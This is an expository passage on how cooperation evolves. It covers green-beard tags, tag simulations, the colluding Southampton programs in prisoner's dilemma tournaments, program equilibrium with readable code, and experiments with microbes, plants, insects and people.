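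Defectors may also retaliate against those who punish them. In a 2008 model by Janssen and Bushman (*Evolution of cooperation, punishment and retaliation* in the Computational Model Library), neither cooperation nor punishment evolves in larger populations if retaliation is possible. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles assume that a heavily outnumbered defector is unlikely to do much harm in return, which is plausible when a group confronts one person but less so if the defectors can also organize.

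## Theory and tournaments on tags and readable programs

Reciprocity, reputation and punishment all require someone to know what a player did earlier, but a visible tag does not, so it might support cooperation between strangers who never meet again. William Hamilton described the simplest case in 1964, and Richard Dawkins named it in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). Dawkins imagined a gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one.

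A green beard produces complete assortment even in a well-mixed population. If a share x of the population carries the gene and the rest are plain defectors, carriers earn (b − c)x on average and defectors earn nothing. Carriers therefore do better even when rare. Biologists have since found a few such genes in nature.

The weakness is a cheat that has the beard but doesn't help. If y is the share of cheats, the average payoffs are:

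- helpers: bx − c(x + y)
- cheats: bx
- individuals without a beard: 0

Cheats always earn more than helpers, because everyone with a beard plays the original donation game. With b = 3 and c = 1, helpers do worse than individuals without a beard once cheats make up more than two-thirds of those with beards. How long a green beard lasts therefore depends on how easily mutation or recombination separates the beard from the helping.

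### A simulation with tags

Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, simulated 100 agents, each with a tag (a number between 0 and 1) and a tolerance. In each generation, each agent meets three others at random and helps those whose tags differ from its own by no more than its tolerance. Helping lowers the helper's score by 0.1 and raises the recipient's by 1. The simulation then compares each agent with another chosen at random and gives an offspring to whichever scored higher. Offspring inherit both numbers, except that one in ten gets a new random tag and one in ten gets a slightly different tolerance.

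Over 30 runs of 30,000 generations, agents helped in 73.6% of meetings. In a typical run, the helping rate starts at about 67% and then falls, because agents with low tolerance receive help from many others and give little. Meanwhile, small clusters of agents with similar tags form by chance. One grows to 75–80% of the population, and its members help each other.

No cluster lasts. Its members rarely meet anyone with a slightly different tag, so selection against tolerance is weak and tolerance drifts upwards. Eventually a mutant appears whose tag is close enough to receive the cluster's help, but whose own tolerance is too low to return it. The mutant's offspring inherit its tag, help each other and replace the old cluster. The rate of helping drops during each takeover and then recovers.

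Clusters consist mostly of relatives. When a cluster first becomes dominant, 79% of its members have exactly the same tag, and ten generations later 97% do. So although the model does without reciprocity, it still relies on common descent.

The result also depends on the number of meetings per generation, the cost of helping and the copying rule. With two meetings per generation instead of three, agents help only 4.3% of the time. With three meetings, raising the cost of helping to 0.3 makes almost no difference, but at 0.5 the rate falls to 25% and at 0.6 to 2%. If agents copy a more successful agent with a probability proportional to its lead, they help 49% of the time with only one meeting per generation, compared with 2% under the original rule.

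In 2002 Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt pointed out that these agents cannot refuse to help someone with an identical tag, because tolerance can't fall below zero and an agent with zero tolerance still helps exact matches. Since most agents soon have identical tags, the rules force most of them to cooperate. The rules also exclude the cheats that undermine a green beard, which have the same tag but don't help. When Roberts and Sherratt reran the simulation with tolerance allowed to fall just below zero, so that agents could refuse everyone, agents helped in only 1.5% of meetings.

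The original modellers reproduced this collapse but attributed it to how often mutation created agents that never help. Under the new rule, half of all mutations to a parent's tolerance of zero produce such an agent, which amounts to one birth in 20. When the modellers made these mutants less common, cooperation returned, although its level depended on the number of meetings, the cost of helping and the copying rule. They accepted that cheats can invade any particular cluster, but argued that a cluster of more reliable helpers can then replace it.

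Roberts and Sherratt were right that the original 73.6% result depended on compulsory helping. *A Minimal Model for Tag-based Cooperation* (2003) traces the swings in tolerance to biased mutation, which makes intolerant agents tolerant more often than it makes tolerant agents intolerant. Without compulsory helping, cooperation depends on whether new clusters of helpers form faster than cheats take over the old ones.

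### Tags that keep changing

Helpers can do worse than cheats within every tag and still do better overall, for the same reason that cooperators can lose within every group and still spread. Suppose half the population is red and half is blue, and helpers help only their own colour. If 90% of reds and 10% of blues are helpers, the average payoffs with b = 3 and c = 1 are:

| | Red | Blue | Both colours |
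|---|---|---|---|
| A helper earns | 0.85 | −0.35 | 0.73 |
| A defector earns | 1.35 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

Helpers earn more overall because most of them are red. The advantage disappears as defectors spread among the reds, so helpers need a steady supply of colours that few defectors have.

In 2006 Vincent Jansen and Minus van Baalen showed how this could happen. In their model individuals interact and reproduce locally, with one trait for beard colour and another for helping those of the same colour. If offspring always inherit the two traits together, the dynamics are unstable and helping dies out. If the traits sometimes separate, many colours coexist and helping persists, even when neighbours are only weakly related. Cheats with a common colour soon run out of helpers to exploit, and helpers with rarer colours, who don't help them, replace them. Helping therefore persists because of the loose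 link between the beard and the helping, which is usually seen as the main weakness of green beards.

Tibor Antal and colleagues derived an exact threshold in 2009 for a well-mixed population. Their tags are positions on a line, offspring sometimes move a step away from their parent's position, and cooperators help only those at their own position. In the most favourable case, where the population is large, tags change often and strategies rarely change, selection favours cooperation if

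b/c > 1 + 2/√3,

or about 2.15. A benefit three times the cost is therefore enough, but only if tags change much faster than the willingness to help.

### Favouring one's own group

Agents can also use tags to decide whom not to help. In 2006 Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod simulated agents of four colours on a grid, where each agent had one rule for neighbours of its own colour and another for everyone else. An agent could help everyone, nobody, only its own colour or only other colours. Helping raised the recipient's chance of reproducing by three times as much as it lowered the helper's, and offspring settled next to their parents. By the end, about three-quarters of the agents helped only their own colour, compared with the quarter expected by chance.

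This shows that favouritism can evolve without any history of conflict between groups, but cooperation may not depend on the colours. *The Geography of Ethnocentrism* reports that cooperation reaches higher levels when the groups are removed from the model, and that the results are sensitive to its geographical assumptions. Jansson (2013), in *Pitfalls in Spatial Modelling of Ethnocentrism*, argues that the model does little to explain ethnocentrism. Limited dispersal makes neighbours likely to be relatives, so selection can favour helping them even without colours. A different colour mainly indicates that a neighbour is unlikely to be close kin.

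### The Southampton programs

A player's behaviour can serve as a tag too. In 1990 the economist Arthur Robson analysed a "secret handshake", in which mutants exchange a signal before playing, cooperate with anyone who returns it and defect against everyone else. They can invade a population of defectors because they lose nothing when they meet one. In a prisoner's dilemma, a later mutant can exploit them by giving the signal and then defecting. In a stag hunt, the handshake can lead to lasting cooperation because a hunter whose partner goes after the stag does best by joining in.

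Teams of programs used handshakes when researchers reran Axelrod's tournament in 2004. The organizers accepted several programs from the same entrant, and in one version of the tournament some moves went wrong at random. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma tournament*, describe how their group at the University of Southampton entered four teams of 28 programs. Each program began every game with a fixed sequence of moves, which told its teammates whether it was an ordinary member or the team's leader. After that it played as follows:

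| | Against the leader | Against an ordinary member | Against an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader | cooperates | defects | plays tit-for-tat |
| An ordinary member | cooperates | cooperates | defects |

A leader that defects against a cooperating member scores almost 1,000 points over 200 rounds with Axelrod's payoffs, compared with 600 for each player under mutual cooperation. An outsider that responds to a member's defections by defecting scores about 200.

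Southampton programs took the top three places among 223 entries. Slany and Kienreich, who had entered rival teams, list the Southampton scores in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* as 117,057, 110,611 and 110,511 in the version without errors. The best program from outside Southampton scored 100,611. Grossman (2004) reports in *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma* that the programs that sacrificed their own scores finished at the bottom of the table, and that about 20 colluding programs would have been enough to win.

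The winning leader played tit-for-tat against outsiders, so its lead came from its helpers rather than from a better way of playing outsiders. The university's announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team* (Lewis, 2004), nevertheless quotes a team member as saying that the solution "beats the standard tit-for-tat strategy".

Errors make a handshake harder to recognize. If one move in ten goes wrong, two programs with a three-move sequence recognize each other only 53% of the time. A longer sequence is less likely to match an outsider's moves by accident, but it is more likely to contain an error. The team therefore used error-correcting codes, developed for sending messages over noisy lines. A 15-move sequence that can tolerate three errors raises the recognition rate to 89%. The team used a simpler 7-move code in 2004 and won the noisy tournament again in 2005 with the 15-move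 version.

### Helping among copies

Rogers and colleagues compare their method to kin selection. Programs use their opening moves to recognize teammates, so members help programs that follow the same rules. An ordinary member could give up its own score because its designers entered the whole team and needed only one program to win. In the same way, a sterile worker in an insect colony spreads copies of its genes by helping the queen reproduce.

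The sacrifice is harder to sustain if each program is copied according to its own score. In tournaments without errors, members that let a leader exploit them generally do badly, so selection would remove them and the leader would lose its helpers. Errors disrupt reciprocity between outsiders, but team members keep cooperating once they have recognized each other. In test runs with five team programs, 18 outsiders and one move in ten going wrong, the leader averaged 2.57 points per round, ordinary members 2.29 and the best outsider 2.22. The team won 94% of competitions in which the tournament was repeated and high scorers received more copies each time.

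A large number of helper programs can also substitute for skill. Slany and Kienreich submitted more than 10,000 copies of a helper, but the organizers admitted only one. Slany and Kienreich estimate that another 10,000 helpers would have given their leader program about 10.1 million points, almost five times what the best Southampton program would have scored in the same tournament.

An outsider that imitates an ordinary member's handshake gains little, because members keep checking that a supposed teammate cooperates and start defecting if it doesn't. An outsider that imitates the leader's handshake gains much more, because ordinary members would let it exploit them for the rest of the game. Rogers and colleagues considered imitation of the leader very unlikely in the tournament. Two programs meet only once, and an outsider that meets an ordinary member never sees the leader's sequence.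 That protection would fail if outsiders could study records of earlier games.

Slany and Kienreich designed a defence against such imitators. Their leader and helpers repeat the handshake during the game, and each time the leader signals how long to wait before the next one. An imitator that knows only the opening moves would soon miss a handshake and lose the helper's cooperation.

A program can even imitate a signal by accident. After a 2005 tournament, Slany and Kienreich found that two low-scoring programs had started cooperating unconditionally with one of their entries, although they had not arranged this. Their entry sometimes offered to cooperate after cooperation had broken down, and these offers seem to have matched a signal that the two programs responded to. The same thing happened with the tournament's winner. Slany and Kienreich conclude that nobody can reliably tell collusion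 from ordinary play, and give a proof that no general procedure for detecting it exists.

### Programs that read each other

A program's source code determines everything it will do, while a handshake reveals only a few moves. *Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) relies on the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In its model, each player submits a program, which reads the other player's program before choosing a move. The game can last a single round, so the players need no shared history or future.

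*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes Tennenholtz's solution for the prisoner's dilemma. Both players submit a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, each then earns 2. A player who submits anything else faces defection and earns at most 0, so neither gains by switching.

This solves the green beard's main problem, because a cheat would need different code and so would no longer match. In an evolving population, matching programs lose nothing against defectors and gain from each other, so they can spread even when rare. They also resist the unconditional cooperators that can spread by chance among tit-for-tat players. An unconditional cooperator helps each matching program it meets and gets nothing back, so it earns −1 each time.

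But the match has to be exact. If a blank space is added to a program, it and its former copies will defect against each other, even though the space doesn't change how the program behaves. Two programmers who independently had the same idea would almost certainly write it differently, and their programs would also defect against each other. If a population contains n equally common versions, the average payoff is (b − c)/n, which is only 0.2 for ten versions. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*.

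Readable code doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. Fortnow (2008) summarizes Tennenholtz's theorem, under which any outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least as much as that player could secure alone. In the donation game, these outcomes include mutual defection. They also include one player always cooperating while the other cooperates half the time, with payoffs of 0.5 and 2.5 respectively. Fortnow extended the theorem to programs whose payoffs shrink the longer they compute.

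### Proof, simulation and similarity

Later versions check what the other program would do instead of how its code is written. In 2014 Mihaly Barasz and colleagues analysed a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other. This follows from the logician Martin Löb's theorem that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.

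Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If P were provable, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates and would therefore cooperate, which would make P true. The formal system can carry out this argument, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. Both programs find the proof and cooperate, even if different people wrote them differently. A defector can't exploit such a program as long as the formal system proves only true statements.

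The program also cooperates with unconditional cooperators, who could therefore spread by chance, as they do among tit-for-tat players. Barasz and colleagues' stricter program avoids this by cooperating only if it can also prove that the opponent would defect against a constant defector. It cooperates with copies of itself and with the simpler program, but defects against unconditional cooperators. Both programs search for proofs about how their opponents will behave, and these are much easier to find for short programs written for the purpose than for large neural networks.

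Oesterheld proposed a program that uses simulation instead. With a small probability ε, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program against its own and copies the opponent's move. The chance of cooperating immediately keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. They always cooperate, after about 1/ε nested runs on average.

If the opponent cooperates with probability p, this program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. Cooperating more often therefore pays for the opponent when

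(1 − ε) × b > c.

This is the condition for tit-for-tat, with 1 − ε in place of the continuation probability w. With b = 3, c = 1 and ε = 0.05, a defector earns 0.15 from each such program. The programs earn 2 from each other and lose 0.05 to each defector, so they do better than defectors if they make up more than 1/38 of the population. Cooper and colleagues point out that simulation, unlike exact matching, treats programs alike if they act alike. But unconditional cooperators can invade these programs as easily as they can invade tit-for-tat.

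Full access to another program's code may be unrealistic. In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues studied agents that see only a number measuring how different they are. An agent can cooperate whenever the difference is small enough. With a suitable measure, this allows the same cooperative outcomes as full access to the code. Agents trained with simple machine-learning methods also learned to cooperate.

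The measure must reflect differences in willingness to help. Suppose that when a player defects one percentage point more often, the measured difference grows and its partner cooperates k percentage points less often. Each extra point of defection then saves the player c but loses it k·b, so cooperation is stable only if k > c/b. Two programs could share nearly all their code and still differ in the few lines that decide whether to help. If the measure didn't count those lines, one program could exploit the other, as a cheat with a green beard exploits green-bearded helpers.

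### What faking a tag must cost

All these methods fail if defectors can fake the tag cheaply. Suppose faking it costs F and helpers can't detect the fake. In a population of helpers with b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs per meeting are:

| Cost of faking (F) | A cheat earns | A helper earns | A defector without the tag earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

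Cheats do worse than helpers once F, the payoff they lose by faking the tag, exceeds c, the amount they save by not helping. But a defector without the tag still gains by faking it unless F exceeds b, the value of the help.

A cheat that can reuse the tag benefits from acquiring it if the total help it then receives outweighs the effort of acquiring it. In the 2004 tournament, an outsider that learned a leader's handshake could have used it against 27 ordinary members for about 200 rounds each. Software makes this problem worse because a program that has the tag can be copied, tag included, with almost no extra effort. Reading source code offers more protection, but none against a defector that can show one program and run another. For AI agents, much therefore depends on whether anyone can verify which system they are dealing with.

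## Experiments with microbes, plants and animals

Biologists can test many of these conditions by breeding organisms under them and comparing how many descendants cooperators and defectors leave. Microbes suit these experiments because they go through dozens of generations in days or weeks. Many also help their neighbours by releasing substances that any nearby cell can use, so a cell that releases nothing can still benefit.

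### Relatives that compete with each other

The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* often lives where usable iron is scarce. It releases siderophores, molecules that bind iron and make it available to any cell that can absorb them. In 2004 Ashleigh Griffin, Stuart West and Angus Buckling compared a normal strain with a mutant that doesn't make the main siderophore. They first showed that the mutant outgrew the normal strain when iron was plentiful, so making the siderophore takes resources away from growth. When iron was scarce, cultures with producers grew denser, and the mutant grew better alongside producers than alone, so the siderophore also helps cells that don't make it.

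The main experiment started with equal numbers of producers and non-producers, spread over 12 tubes. To vary relatedness, the researchers started each tube with either one clone or two. To vary the scale of competition, they either pooled all the tubes before choosing the next founders, so that denser tubes contributed more, or took the same number of colonies from every tube. They ran each combination four times, for about 42 generations. The share of producers changed as follows:

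| | Denser tubes contribute more | Every tube contributes equally |
|---|---|---|
| One clone per tube | rose | no significant change |
| Two clones per tube | fell | fell |

High relatedness was therefore not enough when every tube contributed equally, because producers gained nothing from growing denser. This is much like Taylor's model, where competition between relatives cancels the benefit of helping. Relatedness, the scale of competition and the interaction between them explained 94% of the variation in the producers' final share.

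The non-producers were laboratory mutants, and some microbiologists doubt that non-producers in nature are exploiting other cells, since a cell may stop producing for reasons unrelated to its neighbours. Butaitė, Baumgartner and colleagues (2017), in *Siderophore cheating and cheating resistance shape competition for iron*, found evidence of exploitation in soil and ponds. Many of the communities contained non-producers, which had genes for several receptors that let them take up other bacteria's siderophores. Different producers made different types of siderophore, which protected them from non-producers without a matching receptor.

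### Losing in every group but gaining overall

Under the two-level Price equation, cooperators' share can fall in every group and still rise overall. *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System* (Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler, 2009) reports this result in two engineered strains of *E. coli*. Producers release a molecule that switches on antibiotic resistance in any cell it enters. Non-producers respond to the molecule but don't make it. In medium containing the antibiotic, non-producers outgrew producers in every mixture, but mixtures with more producers grew larger. When the researchers pooled ten mixtures, ranging from about 10% to 95% producers, the overall share of producers rose by an average of 10.5 percentage points.

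The researchers had prepared those mixtures by hand, so they next formed groups at random. They diluted a culture so that each of 288 wells received two or three founding cells on average. They let the cells grow, pooled the wells and repeated this. Producers rose from 10% of the population to more than 95% in five rounds. With an average of 2.5 founders, about half of the variation in the trait lies between wells, well above the one-fifth that cooperators needed in the earlier numerical example of two groups.

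The effect needs small founding groups, because wells with many founders are too alike. Growth must also end before the cultures run out of room. Otherwise, wells with few producers catch up with the others, and producers lose their advantage.

People did the regrouping in this experiment. *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations* describes a bacterial system in which the population's own dynamics create the differences between groups. In this system, a rise in non-producers can come just before cooperation recovers.

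Selection between groups of larger organisms is harder to sustain. According to *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups*, it works best with small groups of close relatives, little migration, and the complete removal of groups that fail. These conditions may be rare in nature, but a breeder can impose them.

In 1996 William Muir reported selecting laying hens, which can injure each other in shared cages, by group performance. He housed hens with the same father in groups of nine and kept or rejected each family as a whole. Mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, according to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* (2014). By then it was similar to that of unselected hens living alone.

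Choosing the best individuals, the usual alternative, can favour animals that do well at their neighbours' expense. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes a test with two lines of Japanese quail that had limited access to food. In one line, breeders selected only for a bird's genetic effect on its own weight. Weight did not increase, and deaths rose by 0.32 per hatch. In the other line, they also selected for a bird's effect on its companions, and weight rose by about half a gram per hatch.

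Muir's cages held relatives, so either kinship or group selection could explain his result. Michael Wade's earlier experiments with flour beetles used randomly assembled groups. Selecting whole groups could raise or lower their population size, while selecting individuals had no effect. Charles Goodnight found the same contrast for leaf area in the plant *Arabidopsis*. These experiments show that selection on groups can change traits that selection on individuals does not, though neither population size nor leaf area directly measures helping.

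### Yeast that settle into a mixture

Cooperators can also persist without groups if each type does better when it is rare. Yeast cells that feed on sucrose must first split it into simpler sugars with an enzyme that works near the cell's outer wall. *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* (2013) describes a 2009 experiment in which Jeff Gore and colleagues mixed cells that produce this enzyme with a strain that lacks it. A producer captures only about 1% of the simple sugar it makes, and the rest drifts away to other cells. Over a wide range of conditions, each type could spread when rare, and the two coexisted stably even though the culture was well mixed.

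The 1% share can protect producers because extra sugar matters most to hungry cells. Suppose a cell's growth is the square root of the sugar it gets, and making the enzyme lowers growth by 0.02. If a share x of the population are producers, everyone gets 0.99x units of sugar and each producer gets another 0.01. Growth is then:

| Share of producers | A producer's growth | A non-producer's growth |
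|---|---|---|
| almost none | 0.08 | 0 |
| 5.8% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.70 |

Producers increase when they make up less than 5.8% of the population and decrease when they make up more. If growth were proportional to sugar, a producer's additional 0.01 would never make up for the 0.02 it loses, and producers would disappear, as in the donation game. Gore and colleagues could shift the outcome by changing the cost of production or the amount of glucose in the medium. *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation* likewise links the spread of cooperation in a microbial population to producers keeping more of what they make.

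A stable mixture may still be vulnerable to sudden stress. In a later experiment, Alvaro Sanchez and Gore abruptly made conditions harsher by diluting the yeast cultures. All the producer-only populations survived, but only one of six mixed populations adapted (Technology Networks, *Cheaters lessen colony survival under stress in yeast experiment*).

But non-producers do not always reduce a population's output. *The Upside of Slackers* (Meadows, 2010) reports that about a tenth of yeast strains naturally lack the enzyme, and that Laurence Hurst and Ivana Gudelj found that a mixture of producers and non-producers gave the highest yield. The two results are compatible because a population can be productive in steady conditions and still cope badly with a sudden change.

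### Green beards in nature

A green-beard gene works only while the mark and the behaviour stay together, and biologists have found several ways in which this happens.

The first clear case involved killing noncarriers rather than helping fellow carriers. Some colonies of the red fire ant have many queens, and every egg-laying queen in them carries one copy of each of two versions of the gene *Gp-9*, B and b. For *Selfish genes*, Keller and Ross (1998) returned young queens to their home colonies and watched how the workers reacted. Among queens 11 to 14 days old, workers attacked 10 of the 11 with two B copies and none of the 338 with at least one b. In a separate test where the researchers let attacks continue, every attacked queen died within 15 minutes.

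Workers with a b copy made most of the attacks, and they seem to have recognized their targets by smell. Nestmates killed four of the ten workers that the researchers had rubbed against BB queens, but none of the ten rubbed against Bb queens.

These workers help b spread by removing rivals without it. The b variant doesn't take over completely, mainly because females with two copies die young. The odour and the attacks may depend on different genes, but the region containing them rarely recombines, so ants inherit it as a block (Ross and Shoemaker, 2018, *Unexpected patterns of segregation distortion at a selfish supergene*). Keller and Ross report no cheats, which would be ants with the b odour but no tendency to attack.

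In the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum*, a single gene can supply both the mark and the help. When food runs out, the separate cells gather and build a fruiting body. Some die to form a stalk, and the rest become spores, which the stalk lifts to where they can spread. Queller, Ponte and colleagues (2003), in *Single-gene greenbeard effects in the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum*, mixed normal cells with cells that lacked *csA*, a gene for a surface protein that sticks to copies of itself on other cells. Cells without the protein were often left behind, and 82% of the spores came from normal cells. On surfaces where even cells without *csA* could join in, the normal cells ended up in the stalk more often, so carrying the gene made them more likely to die.

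The protein that identifies carriers of *csA* also holds the group together, so a cell can't lose one function and keep the other. But nearly all wild slime moulds seem to have the same version of the gene, which limits what we can learn from it about competition today. The defectors in the experiment were laboratory mutants.

A different recognition system in the same species is easier to subvert. It uses two surface proteins, one as a signal and the other as its receptor, while other genes help determine which cells form the stalk. Lehmann, Katoh-Kurasawa and colleagues disabled one of those genes, *rapgapB*, in *Going Against the Family* (2024). The altered cells avoided the stalk and produced more spores in mixtures than they did alone. They exploited only partners with compatible recognition proteins, so they appear to be the kind of cheat theorists had expected, one that keeps the signal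 and the ability to recognize it but loses the altruism.

Such cheats might not take over in the wild. *In the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum, shortened stalks* (2024) reports that nobody has found natural cheats that depend entirely on other cells to build the stalk. Slime moulds often live among their own clones, where such a cheat would have no one to exploit. Even in mixed groups, it shortens the stalk, so fewer spores disperse.

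The yeast gene *FLO1*, the best studied of these cases, produces a surface protein that makes cells stick together in dense clumps. *FLO1 Is a Variable Green Beard Gene that Drives Biofilm-like Cooperation* (Smukalla, Caldara and colleagues, 2008) reports that clumping cells survived peroxide and an antifungal drug more than 100 times as often as separate cells. But clumping slowed growth more than fourfold, and just making the protein reduced a laboratory strain's fitness by about 3%.

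To test whether cells without *FLO1* could also get the protection, the researchers mixed them with *FLO1* cells in equal numbers. Fewer than 1% of the *FLO1* cells stayed outside the clumps, compared with most of the cells that lacked the gene. Repeated treatment with the drug then increased the share of *FLO1* cells. Relatedness in the rest of the genome didn't affect which cells clumped together. When the researchers put *FLO1* into another yeast species, its cells joined the clumps as readily as the original carriers did, and the carriers of both species excluded closer relatives that lacked the gene.

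Non-carriers are probably excluded because carriers bind less strongly to them than to each other. The protein attaches to sugar chains that all yeast cells have on their surface, so two carriers can bind each other, while the bond between a carrier and a non-carrier is one-way. With natural strains, non-carriers still made up 32% of the cells in the clumps. Many end up in the outermost layer, where they have no protection and shield the cells inside. The gene varies widely among strains, and Smukalla and colleagues suggest that continuing competition between cooperators and defectors may be the reason.

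### Enforcement by plants and insects

Soybean plants house bacteria in root nodules. The bacteria convert nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them. Several strains usually share a plant, so a strain that stops supplying nitrogen could live off a host that its competitors keep healthy. In 2003 Toby Kiers and colleagues tested whether the plant prevents this. They replaced the air around some roots with a mixture of argon and oxygen, which left the bacteria with no nitrogen to convert.

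Kiers and colleagues found that bacteria that couldn't supply nitrogen had about half the reproductive success of those that could, whether the treatment covered whole plants, half of a root system or single nodules. In the last two tests, the rest of the plant still received nitrogen, so general starvation can't easily explain the difference. The plant seems to have reduced the oxygen supply to unproductive nodules. Because the plant penalizes bacteria by giving them less, enforcement may save it resources, which would avoid the second-order free-rider problem. But the researchers forced a normal strain to defect and measured its reproduction once, and did not observe a defecting strain competing over many generations.

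Kümmerli and colleagues (2010) did observe selection, again in siderophore-producing bacteria. It favoured cooperation in the treatment where they suppressed competition between producers and non-producers, but not in the one where they allowed it. Relatedness was the same in both treatments, so the difference came from suppressing competition, which changed how much fitness producers lost by cooperating. Since the researchers imposed the suppression, the experiment shows what enforcement can achieve but not how it could evolve.

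Insect colonies enforce cooperation among their own members. Honeybee workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilized eggs, which develop into males. A worker is more closely related to her own sons (1/2) than to the queen's sons (1/4), so she can gain by laying eggs. But because the queen mates with many males, most of the other workers are her half-sisters, whose sons are related to her by only 1/8, so she can also gain by destroying their eggs.

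In 2006 Tom Wenseleers and Francis Ratnieks compared honeybees with nine species of wasp. Fewer workers laid eggs in species whose colonies destroyed a larger share of worker-laid eggs. In colonies with a queen, fewer workers laid eggs where workers were less closely related, because policing was more effective there. Relatedness alone would predict the opposite, which is what they found in colonies that had lost their queen. This is good evidence that enforcement can matter more than kinship, although a comparison of ten species can't rule out that other differences between them explain the pattern.

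### Real inheritance without foresight

The main strength of the selection experiments is that researchers don't have to assume how success turns into offspring. In Griffin, West and Buckling's pooled treatments, denser tubes contributed more founders because they contained more cells, and the founders passed on their genes. Living populations can also produce types that the researchers didn't put there. Smukalla and colleagues sometimes found non-clumping cells in cultures they had started with *FLO1* cells alone. In contrast, the rules of Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod's first tag simulation didn't allow for agents that always refuse to help.

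Most of these experiments began with two known types and ran for a few dozen generations at most, so they are better at showing whether a condition favours helping than at showing which cheats would eventually evolve. The organisms also couldn't foresee a collapse, promise to cooperate or tell others about a defector. Nobody redesigned them between generations either. Muir, for example, could choose which families of hens to breed from, but was limited to the differences that already existed among them.

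## Experiments with people

People, unlike microbes, can think ahead and change their behaviour from one round to the next. In most laboratory experiments, they play anonymously through computers and are paid according to how they score in the game. Researchers change one rule, such as the chance of another round, and compare how often people cooperate.

### How likely another round has to be

In theory, tit-for-tat resists constant defectors once w exceeds c/b. When Roth and Murnighan first varied w in 1978, the effect was modest. Raising it from about 0.1 to 0.9 increased first-round cooperation from 19% to 36%. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, trace this weak result mainly to inexperience, since each person had played only one repeated game under each set of conditions. They pooled 15 later studies, in which 2,415 people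 played a series of games. For payoffs equivalent to b = 3 and c = 1, their estimates of first-round cooperation are:

| Chance of another round (w) | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

With these payoffs, beginners cooperate about half the time, almost regardless of w. As they gain experience, they cooperate more when another round is likely and less when it isn't.

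But people don't reliably cooperate just because w is above c/b. That threshold assumes that the partner is certain to reciprocate. Someone who is unsure also has to consider losing c to a defector. The stricter threshold, called risk dominance, asks whether reciprocating pays against a partner who is equally likely to be a reciprocator or a constant defector. A tit-for-tat player then averages half of (b − c)/(1 − w), minus half of c, while a defector averages half of b. Tit-for-tat does better when

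w > 2c/(b + c).

With b = 3 and c = 1, w must exceed 1/2 instead of 1/3. At w = 0.4, which is between the two thresholds, cooperating is the better choice only for someone who expects at least three-quarters of partners to reciprocate. At w = 0.9, expecting one in 18 to reciprocate is enough.

By the seventh game, people in the pooled studies cooperated in the first round 56% of the time when w was above the stricter threshold and 16% of the time when it was below. When w was between the two thresholds, they cooperated about as rarely as people who play only once. In *Human cooperation*, Rand and Nowak (2013) found that the distance between w and the stricter threshold explained 81% of the variation in first-round cooperation across 14 experimental conditions.

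Meeting even the stricter threshold doesn't guarantee cooperation. In two of the pooled treatments w was 0.875, above both thresholds, but 86% of people cooperated in one and at most 35% in the other. In the second, a cooperator lost about ten times as much to a defector as in the first, relative to the gains from mutual cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that cooperation is common only when even someone who expects few partners to reciprocate would earn more by cooperating. The share of reciprocators at which cooperating earns as much as defecting also determines whether tit-for-tat can spread in an evolving population.

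People also learn from the partners they happen to meet. A player whose last partner opened with cooperation is 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation in the next match, even though the next partner is usually a different person. A few early encounters could therefore largely determine whether a group near the break-even share ends up cooperating or defecting.

Most players always defect, play tit-for-tat, or play "grim", which means cooperating until the partner defects and then never cooperating again. Win-stay, lose-shift was never common, despite its success in simulations. Defectors can return when the share of unconditional cooperators grows by chance, but unconditional cooperators made up 8% of players or less in 16 of the 17 treatments with estimates.

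Repetition sustains cooperation much less well in larger groups. Rand and Nowak report that cooperation almost always fails in repeated public goods games unless players can also target individuals, which both reputation and punishment allow.

### Giving to those who have given

*Cooperation through image scoring in humans* (Wedekind and Milinski, 2000) tested the effect of reputation without direct reciprocity. The 79 participants knew that they would never meet the same person with the roles reversed. In each encounter, a donor decided whether to give money to a receiver and could consider the receiver's record. The researchers scored this record by adding a point for each gift and subtracting one for each refusal. The receivers who got money had higher scores than those who didn't.

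*Cooperation through image scoring* (Russell, Stoilova and Dosoftei, 2020) repeated the experiment with 60 players and found the same preference. Receivers who got money scored 0.92 above their group's average, and those whom donors refused scored 0.46 below it. Nine earlier studies with the same basic design had also found that reputation mattered. But the effect in the replication was not very robust. A second analysis confirmed it only after the researchers left out the 11 players who always gave or always refused.

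Wedekind and Milinski had also found that people who rarely gave were choosier about whom they gave to. Theory predicts something like this when justified refusals lower a person's score just as unjustified ones do, because being choosy then lowers one's own score. The replication found no such pattern.

The replication is stronger evidence that people reward generosity than that generous people earn more. Players' final scores had no significant relationship with their income, which depended mostly on how often the computer chose them as receivers. With only 12 rounds, a good reputation had little time to increase a player's income.

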